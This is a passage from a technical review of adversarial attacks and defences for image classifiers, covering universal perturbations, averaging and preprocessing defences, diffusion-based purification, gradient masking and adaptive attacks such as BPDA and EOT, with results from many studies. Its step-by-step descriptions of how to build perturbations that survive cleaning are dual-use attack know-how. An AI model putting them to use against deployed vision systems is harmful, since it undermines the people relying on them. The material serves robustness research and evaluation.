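Take one pixel value. Suppose that it varies between clean pictures with a standard deviation of 60 steps, and that the attacker adds 8 to it every time. The average over n attacked pictures is the clean average plus 8, with a random error of about 60/√n. The error equals the perturbation when

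n = (60 / 8)² ≈ 56

and falls to a tenth of it when

n = (60 / 0.8)² = 5,625

The defender can compute the clean average beforehand from a large collection of ordinary pictures, subtract it from the average of the attacked pictures to get the perturbation, and then subtract the perturbation from every new picture.

Subtracting even the estimate made from 56 pictures might help, because it replaces a pattern designed to fool the network with an undesigned error of similar size. In *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018) found that random noise of up to 10 steps changed only 10.3% of GoogLeNet's labels, while universal perturbations of the same size changed at least 58.6%. The comparison is rough because averaging a few dozen photographs leaves smooth blotches instead of independent noise.

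The calculation assumes that every picture carries the perturbation and that the attacked pictures otherwise resemble the clean collection. If only one in ten carries it, the average contains 0.8 of a step instead of 8, and the defender needs a hundred times as many pictures for the same relative error. If the attacked pictures were already 3 steps brighter on average than the clean ones, adding more pictures does not remove that error. A multi-attack gives the defender fewer pictures to average, and a list of 160 leaves an error of 4.7 steps.

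Yang, Ci and colleagues (2024) used the same idea in *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* to remove watermarks, which are hidden patterns that identify an image's source. They averaged watermarked images and subtracted the average of unrelated clean ones. They needed over 100 images to remove a typical fixed watermark without leaving obvious traces of other pictures. For one method that adds a fixed pattern, the decoder then read only 24% of the hidden bits correctly, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Watermarks fitted to each image stayed over 95% readable, as the calculation would predict for per-image perturbations.

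Averaging has also defeated universal perturbations, though in radio signals. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (2021), Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues let the defender transmit 10,000 known test signals, subtract each from what arrived, and average the remainders to estimate the perturbation. Subtracting this estimate completely cancelled a single universal perturbation. Known signals make the perturbation much easier to estimate, because the natural variation between inputs drops out. For a camera with a patterned film on its lens, the equivalent would be to photograph a plain grey card. If sensor noise has a spread of 4 steps, averaging 25 photographs would reduce the error to a tenth of the perturbation.

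An attacker can counter this by switching between perturbations. If the attacker uses k unrelated perturbations equally often, the average contains only 1/k of each. Subtracting it from a picture leaves 1 − 1/k of the perturbation in that picture, or 90% if the attacker has ten, and adds traces of the others. Yang and colleagues saw the same effect with watermarks. Removing a single watermark had lowered a detector's score to below 0.2, where 1 is perfect, but after they mixed three watermarks the score stayed above 0.7, even when they averaged 5,000 images.

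An attacker can find many different universal perturbations for the same network. In *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017) computed 25 for each of three networks under an L∞ limit of 10. Each changed at least 80% of labels, and any two were almost at right angles. Bahramali and colleagues trained a generator that makes a new perturbation for every signal. Its first outputs were so alike that averaging still weakened them. When the researchers rewarded the generator for making dissimilar perturbations, averaging no longer helped.

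So averaging is a promising defence against an attacker who can't easily replace the perturbation, such as one who has stuck a film on a lens. It would probably stop working against someone who adds perturbations to image files as soon as they noticed the defence.

### Universal perturbations after cleaning

Mopuri and colleagues measured how well ordinary cleaning works against universal perturbations. Their own attack, GD-UAP, can do without training images. It looks for a perturbation that produces the strongest possible activations at many layers of the network at once, on the theory that this drowns out whatever the picture contributes:

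find δ that maximises log( ‖l₁(δ)‖ × ‖l₂(δ)‖ × … × ‖l_K(δ)‖ ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 10

where lᵢ(δ) is the output of layer i. A stronger version adds δ to random noise with the brightness range of photographs, and another adds it to real photographs.

They tested these perturbations and the original kind from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on a GoogLeNet, with ten cleaning methods and no retraining. The last three columns give the percentage of labels that each perturbation changed:

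| Cleaning | Clean accuracy | GD-UAP, noise | GD-UAP, photographs | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 71.4 | 83.5 | 78.5 |
| Average over 10 crops | 70.9% | 54.3 | 66.6 | not given |
| 3-bit values | 63.2% | 61.3 | 72.3 | 69.6 |
| 2-bit values | 45.5% | 56.8 | 60.5 | 65.4 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 67.5% | 51.2 | 61.4 | 42.6 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 64.2% | 41.8 | 44.6 | 31.4 |
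| Median filter | 51.8% | 47.0 | 44.0 | 37.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 58.1% | 35.6 | 32.7 | 32.8 |
| Image quilting | 51.3% | 36.1 | 34.8 | 25.8 |
| Total-variation minimisation | 50.5% | 31.9 | 30.9 | 26.2 |
| Bilateral filter | 60.3% | 21.5 | 22.3 | 22.7 |

Mopuri and colleagues concluded that universal perturbations still change over 45% of labels under most of the defences. In their figures, this is true of only five of the ten methods, even when each is judged by its most damaging perturbation. The other five do noticeably better, although most of them greatly reduce accuracy on clean images.

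The ranking of the methods by how much they helped is consistent with what each does to a perturbation. Reducing values to 3 bits barely helped, as expected if rounding leaves the average change intact. Smoothing helped most, and it also changed which attack was strongest. The perturbation fitted to photographs did the most damage to the unprotected network, but after Gaussian blurring the one fitted to noise did slightly more. An attack's strength against an undefended network therefore does not reliably predict its strength after cleaning.

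The bilateral filter deserves more credit than Mopuri and colleagues gave it. If they counted changes from the network's label for the same filtered picture without a perturbation, at least 37% of pictures kept a correct label under each perturbation in the table. They called the filter's 9.5-point loss of clean accuracy unacceptable, but Bunzel found a similar average loss of 8.5 points for adversarially trained ImageNet models. Retraining on filtered pictures might also recover some of the accuracy lost to filtering.

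On five other networks, the perturbation fitted to noise still changed between 25% and 36% of labels after bilateral filtering. JPEG compression at quality 50 was a much weaker defence, leaving 77.5% of labels changed on VGG-F, one of the five. For two networks, the published JPEG figures are identical to those with no defence, which looks like a copying error.

In all of these tests, the attacker computed the perturbation without accounting for the cleaning, so a universal perturbation of the same size can do at least as much damage as these figures show.

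Retraining on cleaned images doesn't necessarily stop universal perturbations. In *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) trained two CIFAR-10 networks with smoothing, JPEG compression or total-variation minimisation, then attacked the networks with a striped universal perturbation built using only the labels that a classifier returned. Accuracy dropped to around 50% at an L2 norm of 8 and close to 20% at 16. These may be large perturbations. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is common for CIFAR-10, a norm of 8 spread evenly would move every value by about 37 steps out of 255.

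*Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) reports a similar result for a single perturbation that protects photographs from editing by generative models. The perturbation remained highly effective after diffusion-based cleaning, and did as well as or better than perturbations made for each image. An image editor is not a classifier, so this shows only that using the same perturbation on many images doesn't in itself make it easy to remove.

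### A network trained to remove universal perturbations

A defender can train a filter instead of choosing one by hand. Akhtar and colleagues put a small network, the Perturbation Rectifying Network, in front of a classifier whose parameters stayed fixed. They trained the network on clean and perturbed images so that the classifier would give each rectified image the label it had given the clean original.

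Rectifying a clean picture can slightly reduce accuracy, so a detector decides whether the classifier should receive the rectified picture or the original. The detector breaks the difference between the rectifier's input and output into wave patterns and uses their strengths to judge whether the picture carried a perturbation. If it did, the classifier receives the rectified picture. Otherwise, it receives the original.

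The training set began with 20 real universal perturbations of each type, which were expanded to 250 by adding random multiples of them together. The test set used five more perturbations and 10,000 unseen pictures. The best "defence rate" was 97.5%. This is the accuracy with the defence divided by the unprotected network's accuracy on clean pictures.

The measure makes the defence look better than it is, because only half of the test images were perturbed. Even with no defence, the rate would be roughly 60%. If accuracy on the clean half did not fall, GoogLeNet's rate of 96.4% under L∞ perturbations means that its accuracy on the perturbed half was about 93% of normal, and VGG-F's rate of 92.2% means about 84%. These are still good results, and better than those of any hand-made filter in the table.

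The attacker in these experiments did not know that the rectifier existed. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker with access to the rectifier could compute gradients through it and the classifier together, which would allow stronger attacks. They expected the detector to catch such attacks more easily, but the tests described here used only perturbations computed on the unprotected classifiers.

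An attacker can do better against the rectifier without knowing about it. Mopuri and colleagues tested it on GoogLeNet with perturbations from GD-UAP, a method not used in its training. The rectifier cut the share of labels changed by the familiar kind of perturbation from 78.5% to 21.4%, but when GD-UAP used photographs, the share fell only from 83.5% to 52.5%. A plain bilateral filter, which needs no training, reduced that share to 22.3%. The rectifier's advantage was that it lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. It seems to have learned more about one algorithm's perturbations than about what universal perturbations have in common.

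### Perturbations built to survive transformations

Universal perturbations can be fragile. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2022) examines what happens when a perturbation changes before it reaches the image, as could happen if a sticker on a camera lens sat slightly crooked. On ImageNet, an ordinary universal perturbation changed 95.5% of labels when correctly aligned, but only 16.3% on average after random rotations of up to 20 degrees.

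An attacker who expects such changes can prepare for them. With τ for a random transformation, Xu and Singh's task is to

find u that maximises the average of L(f(x + τ(u)), f(x)) over pictures x and transformations τ, with ‖u‖ ≤ ε

Their algorithm, RobustUAP, works through the training pictures in batches:

1. Draw 738 random transformations and apply each to the current perturbation.
2. Add the results to the pictures in the batch, average the loss, and use PGD to improve the perturbation.
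3. Estimate how many transformed copies still work, and return to step 2 until the share is high enough. Then take the next batch.

The number 738 comes from a standard bound on sampling error, ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²). With that many independent draws, the estimated share is within 5 percentage points of the true share at least 95% of the time.

The table gives the percentage of transformed copies that still worked, which Xu and Singh defined as changing more than 60% of labels. "Combined" means small random rotations, shifts, shears, and changes of size, brightness and contrast, all applied together.

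| | Ordinary universal perturbation | Simple gradient descent over transformations | RobustUAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, rotation up to 20° | 0.0 | 69.9 | 93.2 |
| ImageNet, shift up to 2 pixels | 35.9 | 96.1 | 97.1 |
| ImageNet, combined | 0.0 | 63.1 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-10, combined | 0.0 | 58.3 | 79.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from including transformations in the search, since even simple gradient descent does well when it includes them. Without any transformation, the RobustUAP perturbation for the combined case still changed 91.3% of ImageNet labels, only 4.2 points fewer than the ordinary perturbation.

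The attacker doesn't have to know the exact transformation. Xu and Singh trained a perturbation on random mixtures of generic changes to frequencies, positions and colours. After JPEG compression, which was not part of the training, 73.3% of copies still worked, compared with 3.9% for a perturbation trained only on simulated fog.

These figures don't translate directly into success against preprocessing. Xu and Singh transformed the perturbation and then added it to an untouched picture, while a defender transforms the two together. For a linear transformation g, such as a rotation, a shift or a Gaussian blur, this makes little difference, because

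g(x + u) = g(x) + g(u)

With a linear transformation, the perturbation reaches the classifier in the same form whether it is transformed alone or with the image, and only the picture behind it differs. Compression, median filtering and quilting are not linear, so their effect on a perturbation can depend on the underlying picture. This is true of JPEG, so the 73.3% figure is weak evidence about a defender who compresses the whole image. The algorithm also needs differentiable transformations, so it cannot use quilting directly.

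Adversarial training stopped the same attack almost entirely. In the combined CIFAR-10 test, 0.2% of transformed copies worked on a network with standard adversarial training, which had a clean accuracy of 83.5% and took 48 minutes to train. When Xu and Singh instead trained a network on their own transformation-resistant perturbations, 0.4% worked, clean accuracy was 90.1%, and training took 12 minutes.

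## Whether preprocessing survives an attacker who knows about it

An attacker who knows that a defender compresses or blurs every picture can attack the preprocessing and the network as a single model. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, put JPEG compression in front of an ImageNet classifier and allowed changes of up to 4/255. When the attacker ignored the compression, the classifier labelled 65.7% of pictures correctly. When the attacker computed gradients through a smooth version of JPEG, accuracy was 8.7% after ten steps of PGD and 0.3% after 400.

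### Gradient masking

Some preprocessing steps withstand PGD for much longer, but this may only be gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient less useful to the attacker without removing the model's errors. Rounding masks the gradient because a tiny change to a pixel value usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. Random noise can mask the gradient by changing its direction on every run.

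If a cleaning step has no useful gradient, the attacker can substitute one. The attacker runs the real cleaning step to get the network's output, then computes the gradient as if that step had been a smoother function. The simplest choice is a function that returns its input unchanged. Researchers call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

Räber and colleagues found a clear case of gradient masking in Hyperprior, a neural network trained to compress images. With a budget of 4/255, 400 steps of PGD through Hyperprior's own gradients left accuracy at 78.9%, compared with 79.2% without an attack. Replacing the gradient with random numbers also gave 79.2%, so the real gradient was barely more useful than noise. Accuracy was still 77.8% at 16/255, which is another warning sign, since a weak defence should fail quickly as the budget grows. When the researchers instead used gradients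 from a second network trained to imitate Hyperprior, accuracy at 4/255 fell to 1%.

### Expectation over transformation

Random defences call for another remedy, expectation over transformation, or EOT. Let t₁ to t_K be K random draws of the cleaning step. The attacker follows the average gradient

g = (1/K) × the sum over k of ∇L(f(t_k(x + δ)), y)

instead of the gradient for a single draw. Whatever is peculiar to one draw tends to cancel, and whatever most draws have in common remains. With 100 independent draws, the random part shrinks to about a tenth of its size. The price is that every step of the attack takes K times as much computing, which tempts evaluators to use too few draws.

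### A defence built from several resolutions

A year after the multi-attack paper, its author helped to design a random defence. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, took their inspiration from the human eye, which moves constantly and sees much of a scene blurred. Their classifier looks at several versions of a picture at once:

1. Make copies of the 32 × 32 picture at 32 × 32, 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels.
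2. Add random noise to each copy, enlarge it to full size, and add noise again. Also shift each copy by up to 3 pixels and slightly change its contrast and colour, all at random.
3. Stack the four copies into one input with 12 channels instead of three.
4. Attach a small linear classifier to each layer of the network, a ResNet152, and combine the layers' predictions.

The last step relies on the fact that an attack on the final layer has little effect on earlier layers. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan perturbed images to make the network's final output wrong, the classifiers on most intermediate layers still predicted the correct class.

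Averaging the layers' logits would let one badly fooled layer override the others. Suppose four layers give a picture 5 for dog and 0 for car, and a fooled fifth layer gives it 0 for dog and 30 for car. The averages are 4 for dog and 6 for car, so the picture would be classified as a car. The researchers' alternative, CrossMax, first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. The four layers now have 0 for dog and −5 for car, and the fifth has −30 for dog and 0 for car. CrossMax then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, which changes nothing here, and takes the third-highest score for each class. Dog gets 0 and car gets −5, so the picture is still classified as a dog.

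Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested a group of three such classifiers at 8/255, using the version of AutoAttack meant for random defences. They reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without any adversarial training. The best leaderboard scores at the time were 73.71% and 42.67%, both from networks with heavy adversarial training. Light adversarial training raised the group's scores to 78% and 51%.

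The tests used only 128 images for CIFAR-10 and 512 for CIFAR-100. The same results list accuracies below the headline figures after the last attack in the suite, 68.8% for CIFAR-10 and 37.3% for CIFAR-100. The headline figures seem to come from running the attacked images through the network again with fresh random noise.

There were good reasons besides the scores to take the defence seriously. When the researchers started from a plain grey image and followed the network's gradients towards a class such as "apple", they got a picture that people recognise as an apple. The same procedure on an ordinary network gives something like noise. Badly masked gradients shouldn't produce a recognisable picture, and adversarially trained networks are also known for gradients that people can interpret. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed the general hypothesis that a model will be robust if attacks on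 it typically make sense to people.

### The independent evaluation

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the released code and then looked for masking. They plotted the loss around a picture and found a spiky surface, which became much smoother when they froze the random choices. They also rebuilt the network's last layer so that every picture had an allowed perturbation that would make the network mislabel it. The original attack succeeded on this network only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to show that the real defence worked.

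CrossMax was a second source of masking. The score for a class depends on whichever layer happens to rank third, and the ranking changes as the attacker moves. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by computing perturbations on a copy of the network that used a plain average, then trying them on the real one. They built up the attack in stages, with a budget of 8/255 and 100 test pictures for each dataset:

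| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EOT added | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

A sample of 100 pictures has a sampling error of about 3 points, far too small to explain a fall from 61.8% to 10.9%. The attack also took only known techniques and patience. The result is strong evidence against the original claim and against using interpretable gradients as a sign of robustness.

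The first version of the evaluation, in November 2024, wrongly reported accuracy close to zero. Fort found the mistake while trying to reproduce the attack and explains it in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks* (2025). The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, each starting from the picture the previous round had produced. The code limited each round's change to 8/255 from that starting picture instead of from the original. The largest change was about 30.5/255 after four rounds and could reach 160/255 after 20. Zhang and a senior co-author, Florian Tramèr, acknowledged the error in December. For the corrected version, the team saved every attacked picture to disk and checked it with a separate program.

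Fort ran properly limited attacks on a stronger version of the defence, which combined all 54 layers, and measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Fort called this figure preliminary. It is somewhat better than 13.6% but less than half the accuracy originally claimed.

Fort also argued that some of the successful attacks aren't really errors by the classifier. At a lecture, Fort showed the audience an attacked picture of a house that the classifier had labelled a road and one of the sea that it had labelled a mountain. Given a short list of classes, people chose the same labels as the classifier. This is a fair objection to counting every changed label as a failure, but it rests on two pictures, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of the successful perturbations were interpretable.

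Outsiders haven't tested the versions with the highest scores. Zhang and colleagues used the released code because the larger models and those with adversarial training weren't public. Adversarial training should add some real robustness, but the 78% score is little help in estimating how much, because AutoAttack overstated the accuracy of the released CIFAR-10 version by about 50 points.

### Adding noise and regenerating the image

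Most recent work on preprocessing relies on diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To clean a picture, the defender starts partway through this process:

1. Mix the picture x with random noise: x′ = √a × x + √(1 − a) × noise.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise in small steps.
3. Classify the result.

The number a sets how much of the original picture is kept. In DiffPure, the method that made this approach popular in 2022, a is about 0.9 for CIFAR-10. With the usual noise schedule, that is like adding noise with a standard deviation of roughly 43 steps out of 255, which is easily enough to hide a perturbation of 8 steps. The model then has to estimate the details that the noise covered.

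More noise hides more of the perturbation but also more of the picture, so the model may turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) calls this purification error.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) found that purification moves an attacked picture further from the original. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance from the clean picture rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. The purifier replaces a small, harmful change with a larger one that is mostly random and harmless.

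### How the measured robustness of purification fell

DiffPure runs a large network about a hundred times in a row, and an exact gradient requires the intermediate results of every run. Storing them all takes too much memory, so early evaluations relied on approximations. Lee and Kim (2023) compared the available attacks in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* and recommended PGD with full gradients and EOT. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) saved memory by recomputing intermediate results as needed, which let them use 200 steps of PGD with 20 random draws per step.

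Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, then found faults in all the earlier code for exact gradients. For example, a rounding error in some of it made the gradient calculation use slightly different time steps from the purification. Like Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) in *DiffHammer*, they also objected to how most evaluators scored random defences, which was to purify the final attacked picture once and check the label.

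Suppose that an attacked picture gets a wrong label in 20% of purifications. If it is purified once, the defence succeeds 80% of the time. If the attacker can submit it ten times and needs only one error, the defence succeeds 11% of the time (0.8^10). If the defender purifies it ten times and returns the majority label, the defence succeeds about 97% of the time. The measured success rate against the same perturbation therefore depends heavily on how many times the picture is purified and how the results are combined.

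The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under successive evaluations. All but the last used a budget of 8/255. The classifiers and samples of test images varied, so small differences mean little.

| Evaluation | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.4% |
| Original DiffPure evaluation, repeated by Li and colleagues | 71.3% |
| Lee and Kim's attack, repeated by Li and colleagues | 51.1% |
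| Li and colleagues | 45.8% |
| Liu and Wei, same random numbers in attack and test | 23.7% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority of ten purifications | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues, all ten purifications must be correct | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues, low-frequency attack, majority of 128 | 3.1% |

Liu and Wei's figure measures the protection that would remain if the defender's random numbers leaked. A real attacker doesn't know which numbers the defender will draw. In the same setup with fresh random numbers, plain PGD left 71.9% accuracy, so roughly two-thirds of the apparent robustness depended on the attacker not knowing the draw. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 29.5%.

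The relevant score is 17.2% for a website that lets people upload a picture as often as they like. A defender who can run ten purifications per picture gets 39.5%, about half the score of the best adversarially trained networks.

Researchers disagree about whether EOT is the right tool here. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging over all draws pulls the attack in conflicting directions, so they concentrate on the draws that are easiest to fool. Kassis and colleagues repeated this attack with corrected gradients. When one error in ten counted as a success, it left accuracy at 10.2%, compared with 17.2% for the standard attack, but under majority voting the two attacks were almost equal. Kassis and colleagues attribute the 7-point gap to chance, but 18 images out of 256 seems large for that. A selective attack may instead be better suited to an attacker who needs only one success.

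MimicDiffusion was a more extreme case of masking. It generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its published accuracy under attack was over 92%, but the original evaluation left out the gradients that pass through the guidance, which is the only route from the input to the label. When Kassis and colleagues included them, accuracy fell to about 26% with majority voting, and to under 3% when a single error in 128 purifications counted as a failure.

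The low-frequency attack in the last row of the table replaces the pixel budget with a limit on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. It passes the picture through filters that replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and fits the weights separately at every pixel. The resulting smooth changes resemble natural variation, so the purifier tends to keep them. On ImageNet, DiffPure's accuracy fell to zero even with majority voting. The attack also reduced an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 0.78%, so both kinds of defence are vulnerable to it.

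### Newer purifiers

Li and colleagues retrained the diffusion model to turn noisy attacked pictures back into clean ones, which adds some adversarial training to the purifier. Their method scored an average of 4.4 points higher than DiffPure on CIFAR-10. *TARO* (2026) reports that a purifier based on optimisation resisted the low-frequency attack much better than standard purifiers, two of which fell to 0.0% accuracy.

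Nguyen and colleagues used more noise than earlier purifiers and added a correction that keeps the result within a ring-shaped region around the input. They reported 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255. Their purifier needs fewer than 38 steps, so exact gradients are practical, which makes the score more believable than DiffPure's early ones. But AutoAttack badly overstated the robustness of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's random defence, and may do so here. They wrongly describe the score as a record for both purification and adversarial training. The leading adversarially trained ImageNet model on RobustBench has 62.12% at the same budget.

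Purification still looks excellent in tests where the attacker doesn't know about it. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) concluded that diffusion-based purification neutralises perturbations like those from AutoAttack, which reduced a ResNet-50 on ImageNet to 0% accuracy. The attack targeted only the classifier, so this result doesn't apply to an attacker who knows about the purifier.

### Compression that fills in realistic detail

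Räber and colleagues looked for a purifier that required little enough computation to attack thoroughly. Learned compressors discard detail, and some are trained to replace it with plausible detail, such as a leaf-like texture where the compressed file no longer records the leaves. One of these, CRDR, has an adjustable setting for realism, so they could compare different levels of realism within a single system. CRDR uses no randomness, so the attacker doesn't need EOT.

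These are the accuracies of a ResNet-50 behind CRDR on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, under PGD with full gradients:

| Realism and attack | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, 10 steps | 62.0% | 36.1% | 24.4% | 13.9% |
| High, 400 steps | 62.0% | 19.2% | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| Low, 400 steps | 46.1% | 7.7% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Realism helps even against a long attack. At 4/255, accuracy with high realism barely changed between 200 and 400 steps, so it may be close to the true value for this attack. The researchers also tried BPDA with different substitutes, gradients from other realism settings, and an attack aimed only at distorting the compressor's output. None did much better than PGD with full gradients at 4/255 or 8/255.

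They concluded that the advantage of realism isn't due to gradient masking. The evidence for this is fairly good, because the loss surface was no rougher with high realism than with low. But in both cases it was about six times as rough as the undefended classifier's, so some masking probably remains.

CRDR's protection is also modest. At 4/255, it scores 19.2% after 400 attack steps, less than a third of what the best adversarially trained ImageNet networks achieve. Many published comparisons use ten steps, which nearly doubles CRDR's score. When Räber and colleagues combined the two defences by putting CRDR in front of 11 leading models from RobustBench, it lowered the accuracy of every one.

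### What randomness costs a shared perturbation

All of these scores come from per-image attacks. Adversarial risk is still an upper limit on universal risk when the defence is random, as long as both risks average over the defender's draws. At 8/255, that limit is at least 60.5% errors for DiffPure with a majority of ten, compared with about 26% for the leading adversarially trained network. A shared perturbation might do far less damage, because it has to work on many images and on many random versions of each.

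The linear model with overlapping directions gives a rough estimate of how much longer a perturbation must be to work for every random draw. Suppose a perturbation of length r is enough to change the label for one known draw. If the average cosine between perturbations computed for different draws is c, the necessary length levels off at r/√c as the number of draws grows. Liu and Wei computed perturbations for the same pictures under two different fixed draws and found an average cosine of only 0.08, so in this model, covering every draw for a picture takes a perturbation about 3.5 times as long as covering one.

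If the directions for different pictures are orthogonal, N pictures require another factor of √N. An L2 budget of ε is then enough for

N = c × (ε / r)²

pictures, or 8% of the number that an attacker could change if the draw were known. This fits Fort's finding that larger groups of networks are harder to attack with one perturbation. The 8% is only an estimate, since it comes from one purifier and assumes flat boundaries.

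Randomness is especially a problem for a multi-attack that must succeed on every picture in its list. If each of 160 pictures gets its target label in 90% of independent draws, the chance that all of them do so at once is 0.9^160, or about one in 21 million. But most of the pictures would still get the wrong label on any run, which may be enough for many attackers.

A universal perturbation may lose much less. It already relies on something that different pictures have in common, and if that also persists from one random draw to the next, the randomness weakens the attack only a little. Xu and Singh's search for universal perturbations that withstand rotations and shifts was effectively EOT, and it succeeded with little loss, but those transformations were mild compared with regenerating the picture.

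In Liu and Wei's study of purification, a diffusion model with its random draw fixed shrank a cloud of random perturbations to about a quarter of its original radius. According to their theory, though, the model largely preserves changes that turn one natural-looking image into another. This is another reason for concern, because a purifier might well keep the recognisable scenery in Mummadi and colleagues' street-scene perturbation.

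Realistic compression may be harder for a shared perturbation to defeat. Räber and colleagues noticed that the perturbations that defeated it mostly altered the edges of objects, which one fixed pattern can't do in every picture.

### A universal perturbation tested on image editing

None of these evaluations tested a universal perturbation or a multi-attack on a classifier with a diffusion purifier, probably in part because of the computing time. Even at Nguyen and colleagues' speed of 1.08 seconds per ImageNet picture, one pass through 10,000 pictures, purifying each 20 times, would take 60 hours on a high-end chip, not counting the time to compute gradients.

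The closest direct test concerns image editing. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* describes a single perturbation, limited to 10/255, that makes an editing model treat any photograph as a picture of something else, such as a tiger. The researchers trained it on 10,000 pictures with captions and tested it on 500 others. They measured how similar each edited picture was to its source, using features from CLIP, a model that relates images to text. A lower number means that the perturbation disrupted the editing more:

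| Treatment of the picture before editing | Similarity of edit to source |
|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.744 |
| Perturbation, no purification | 0.673 |
| Perturbation, then Conditional DiffPure | 0.683 |
| Perturbation, then JPEG | 0.698 |
| Perturbation, then GrIDPure | 0.717 |
| Perturbation, then Noisy Upscaling | 0.723 |

By this measure, 86% of the effect survived Conditional DiffPure, but only 38% survived GrIDPure and 30% survived Noisy Upscaling, both of which also use diffusion models. These shares may be too high, because purification can itself make an edit less like the source, and the 0.744 comes from unpurified pictures. The perturbation wasn't designed to withstand any of the purifiers, so a better-informed attacker could probably preserve more of the effect.

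These results are weak evidence about classifiers. They measure how much worse an edit becomes, and a surviving effect of 30% could change almost none of a classifier's labels or a great many. The perturbation also targeted the internals of a diffusion model, and may have disrupted the purifiers for the same reason that it disrupted the editor. A universal perturbation computed on an ordinary classifier would lack that advantage unless the attacker included the purifier when computing it.

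## What happens when the strength or resolution changes

Fort also used the multi-attack method on a single picture at several strengths, with a different label for each. In one case, a 32 × 32 photograph of an aeroplane received ImageNet labels 111, 222, 333, 444 and 555 at five whole-number strengths. Each label also held at strengths just above and below its whole number, so the attacker doesn't have to set the strength exactly. In another case, at a higher resolution, a picture of a container ship received ten chosen labels as the strength of one perturbation increased.

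Fort optimised the scale-independent attack to produce the same label at every multiple from 1 to 60. The picture showed a red-breasted merganser, a kind of duck, and the target label was "nematode", a kind of worm. The network returned "nematode" at all sixty multiples and at the strengths in between. It continued to do so up to a multiple of about 160, well beyond the range Fort had optimised for.

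### Why a label can hold along a line

In a linear classifier, the score of class k at strength α is

aₖ + sₖ × α

where aₖ is its score for the original picture and sₖ is the rate at which P raises it. The class with the largest s eventually overtakes all the others and stays ahead for good. A network such as Fort's ResNet50, built from ReLUs and linear layers, behaves in a similar way. Along any straight line, its scores consist of a finite number of straight pieces, and the last piece goes on forever. In every direction, then, the label stops changing sooner or later, if nothing limits the pixel values. The stretch from 60 to 160 is therefore less surprising than the beginning of the line, where P had to change the label at its weakest.

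The ten labels are better evidence that the regions around a picture are intricate. In the linear formula, one class can overtake another as α grows only if it started with a lower score, so the labels can appear only in order of their original scores, from highest to lowest. Fort took every hundredth class in numerical order. The chance that these ten classes started in the required order is 1 in 10!, or about one in 3.6 million, so the network's scores must have departed substantially from straight lines as α grew.

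### Which strengths a budget covers

Suppose that no perturbation with an L∞ norm of at most 8/255 makes a network mislabel a particular picture, and that the perturbation P has a norm of 1/255. The norm of αP is then α/255. The first eight of the 60 multiples, and all the strengths between them, are within the 8/255 limit, so none of them makes the network mislabel the picture. The other 52 exceed the limit, and robustness at 8/255 does not guarantee that the network labels the picture correctly at those strengths.

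A scale-independent attack that must work at all sixty multiples fails on this picture. But P could still work from 9P to 60P, which may be enough for an attacker who doesn't need the first eight. The network's robust accuracy at the weakest strength limits an attacker who needs the wrong label at every strength, while an attacker who can choose the strength is limited only by robust accuracy at the strongest. Based on the scores of the adversarially trained ResNet50 that Crawford and colleagues tested, a shared perturbation could cause errors on at most 38.4% of pictures at 8P and 85.8% at 16P.

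At 60P, a pixel value of 120 can become anything from 60 to 180, which people would certainly notice. If P is small enough for 60P to stay within 8/255, saving the picture as an ordinary image file rounds away P, 2P and 3P.

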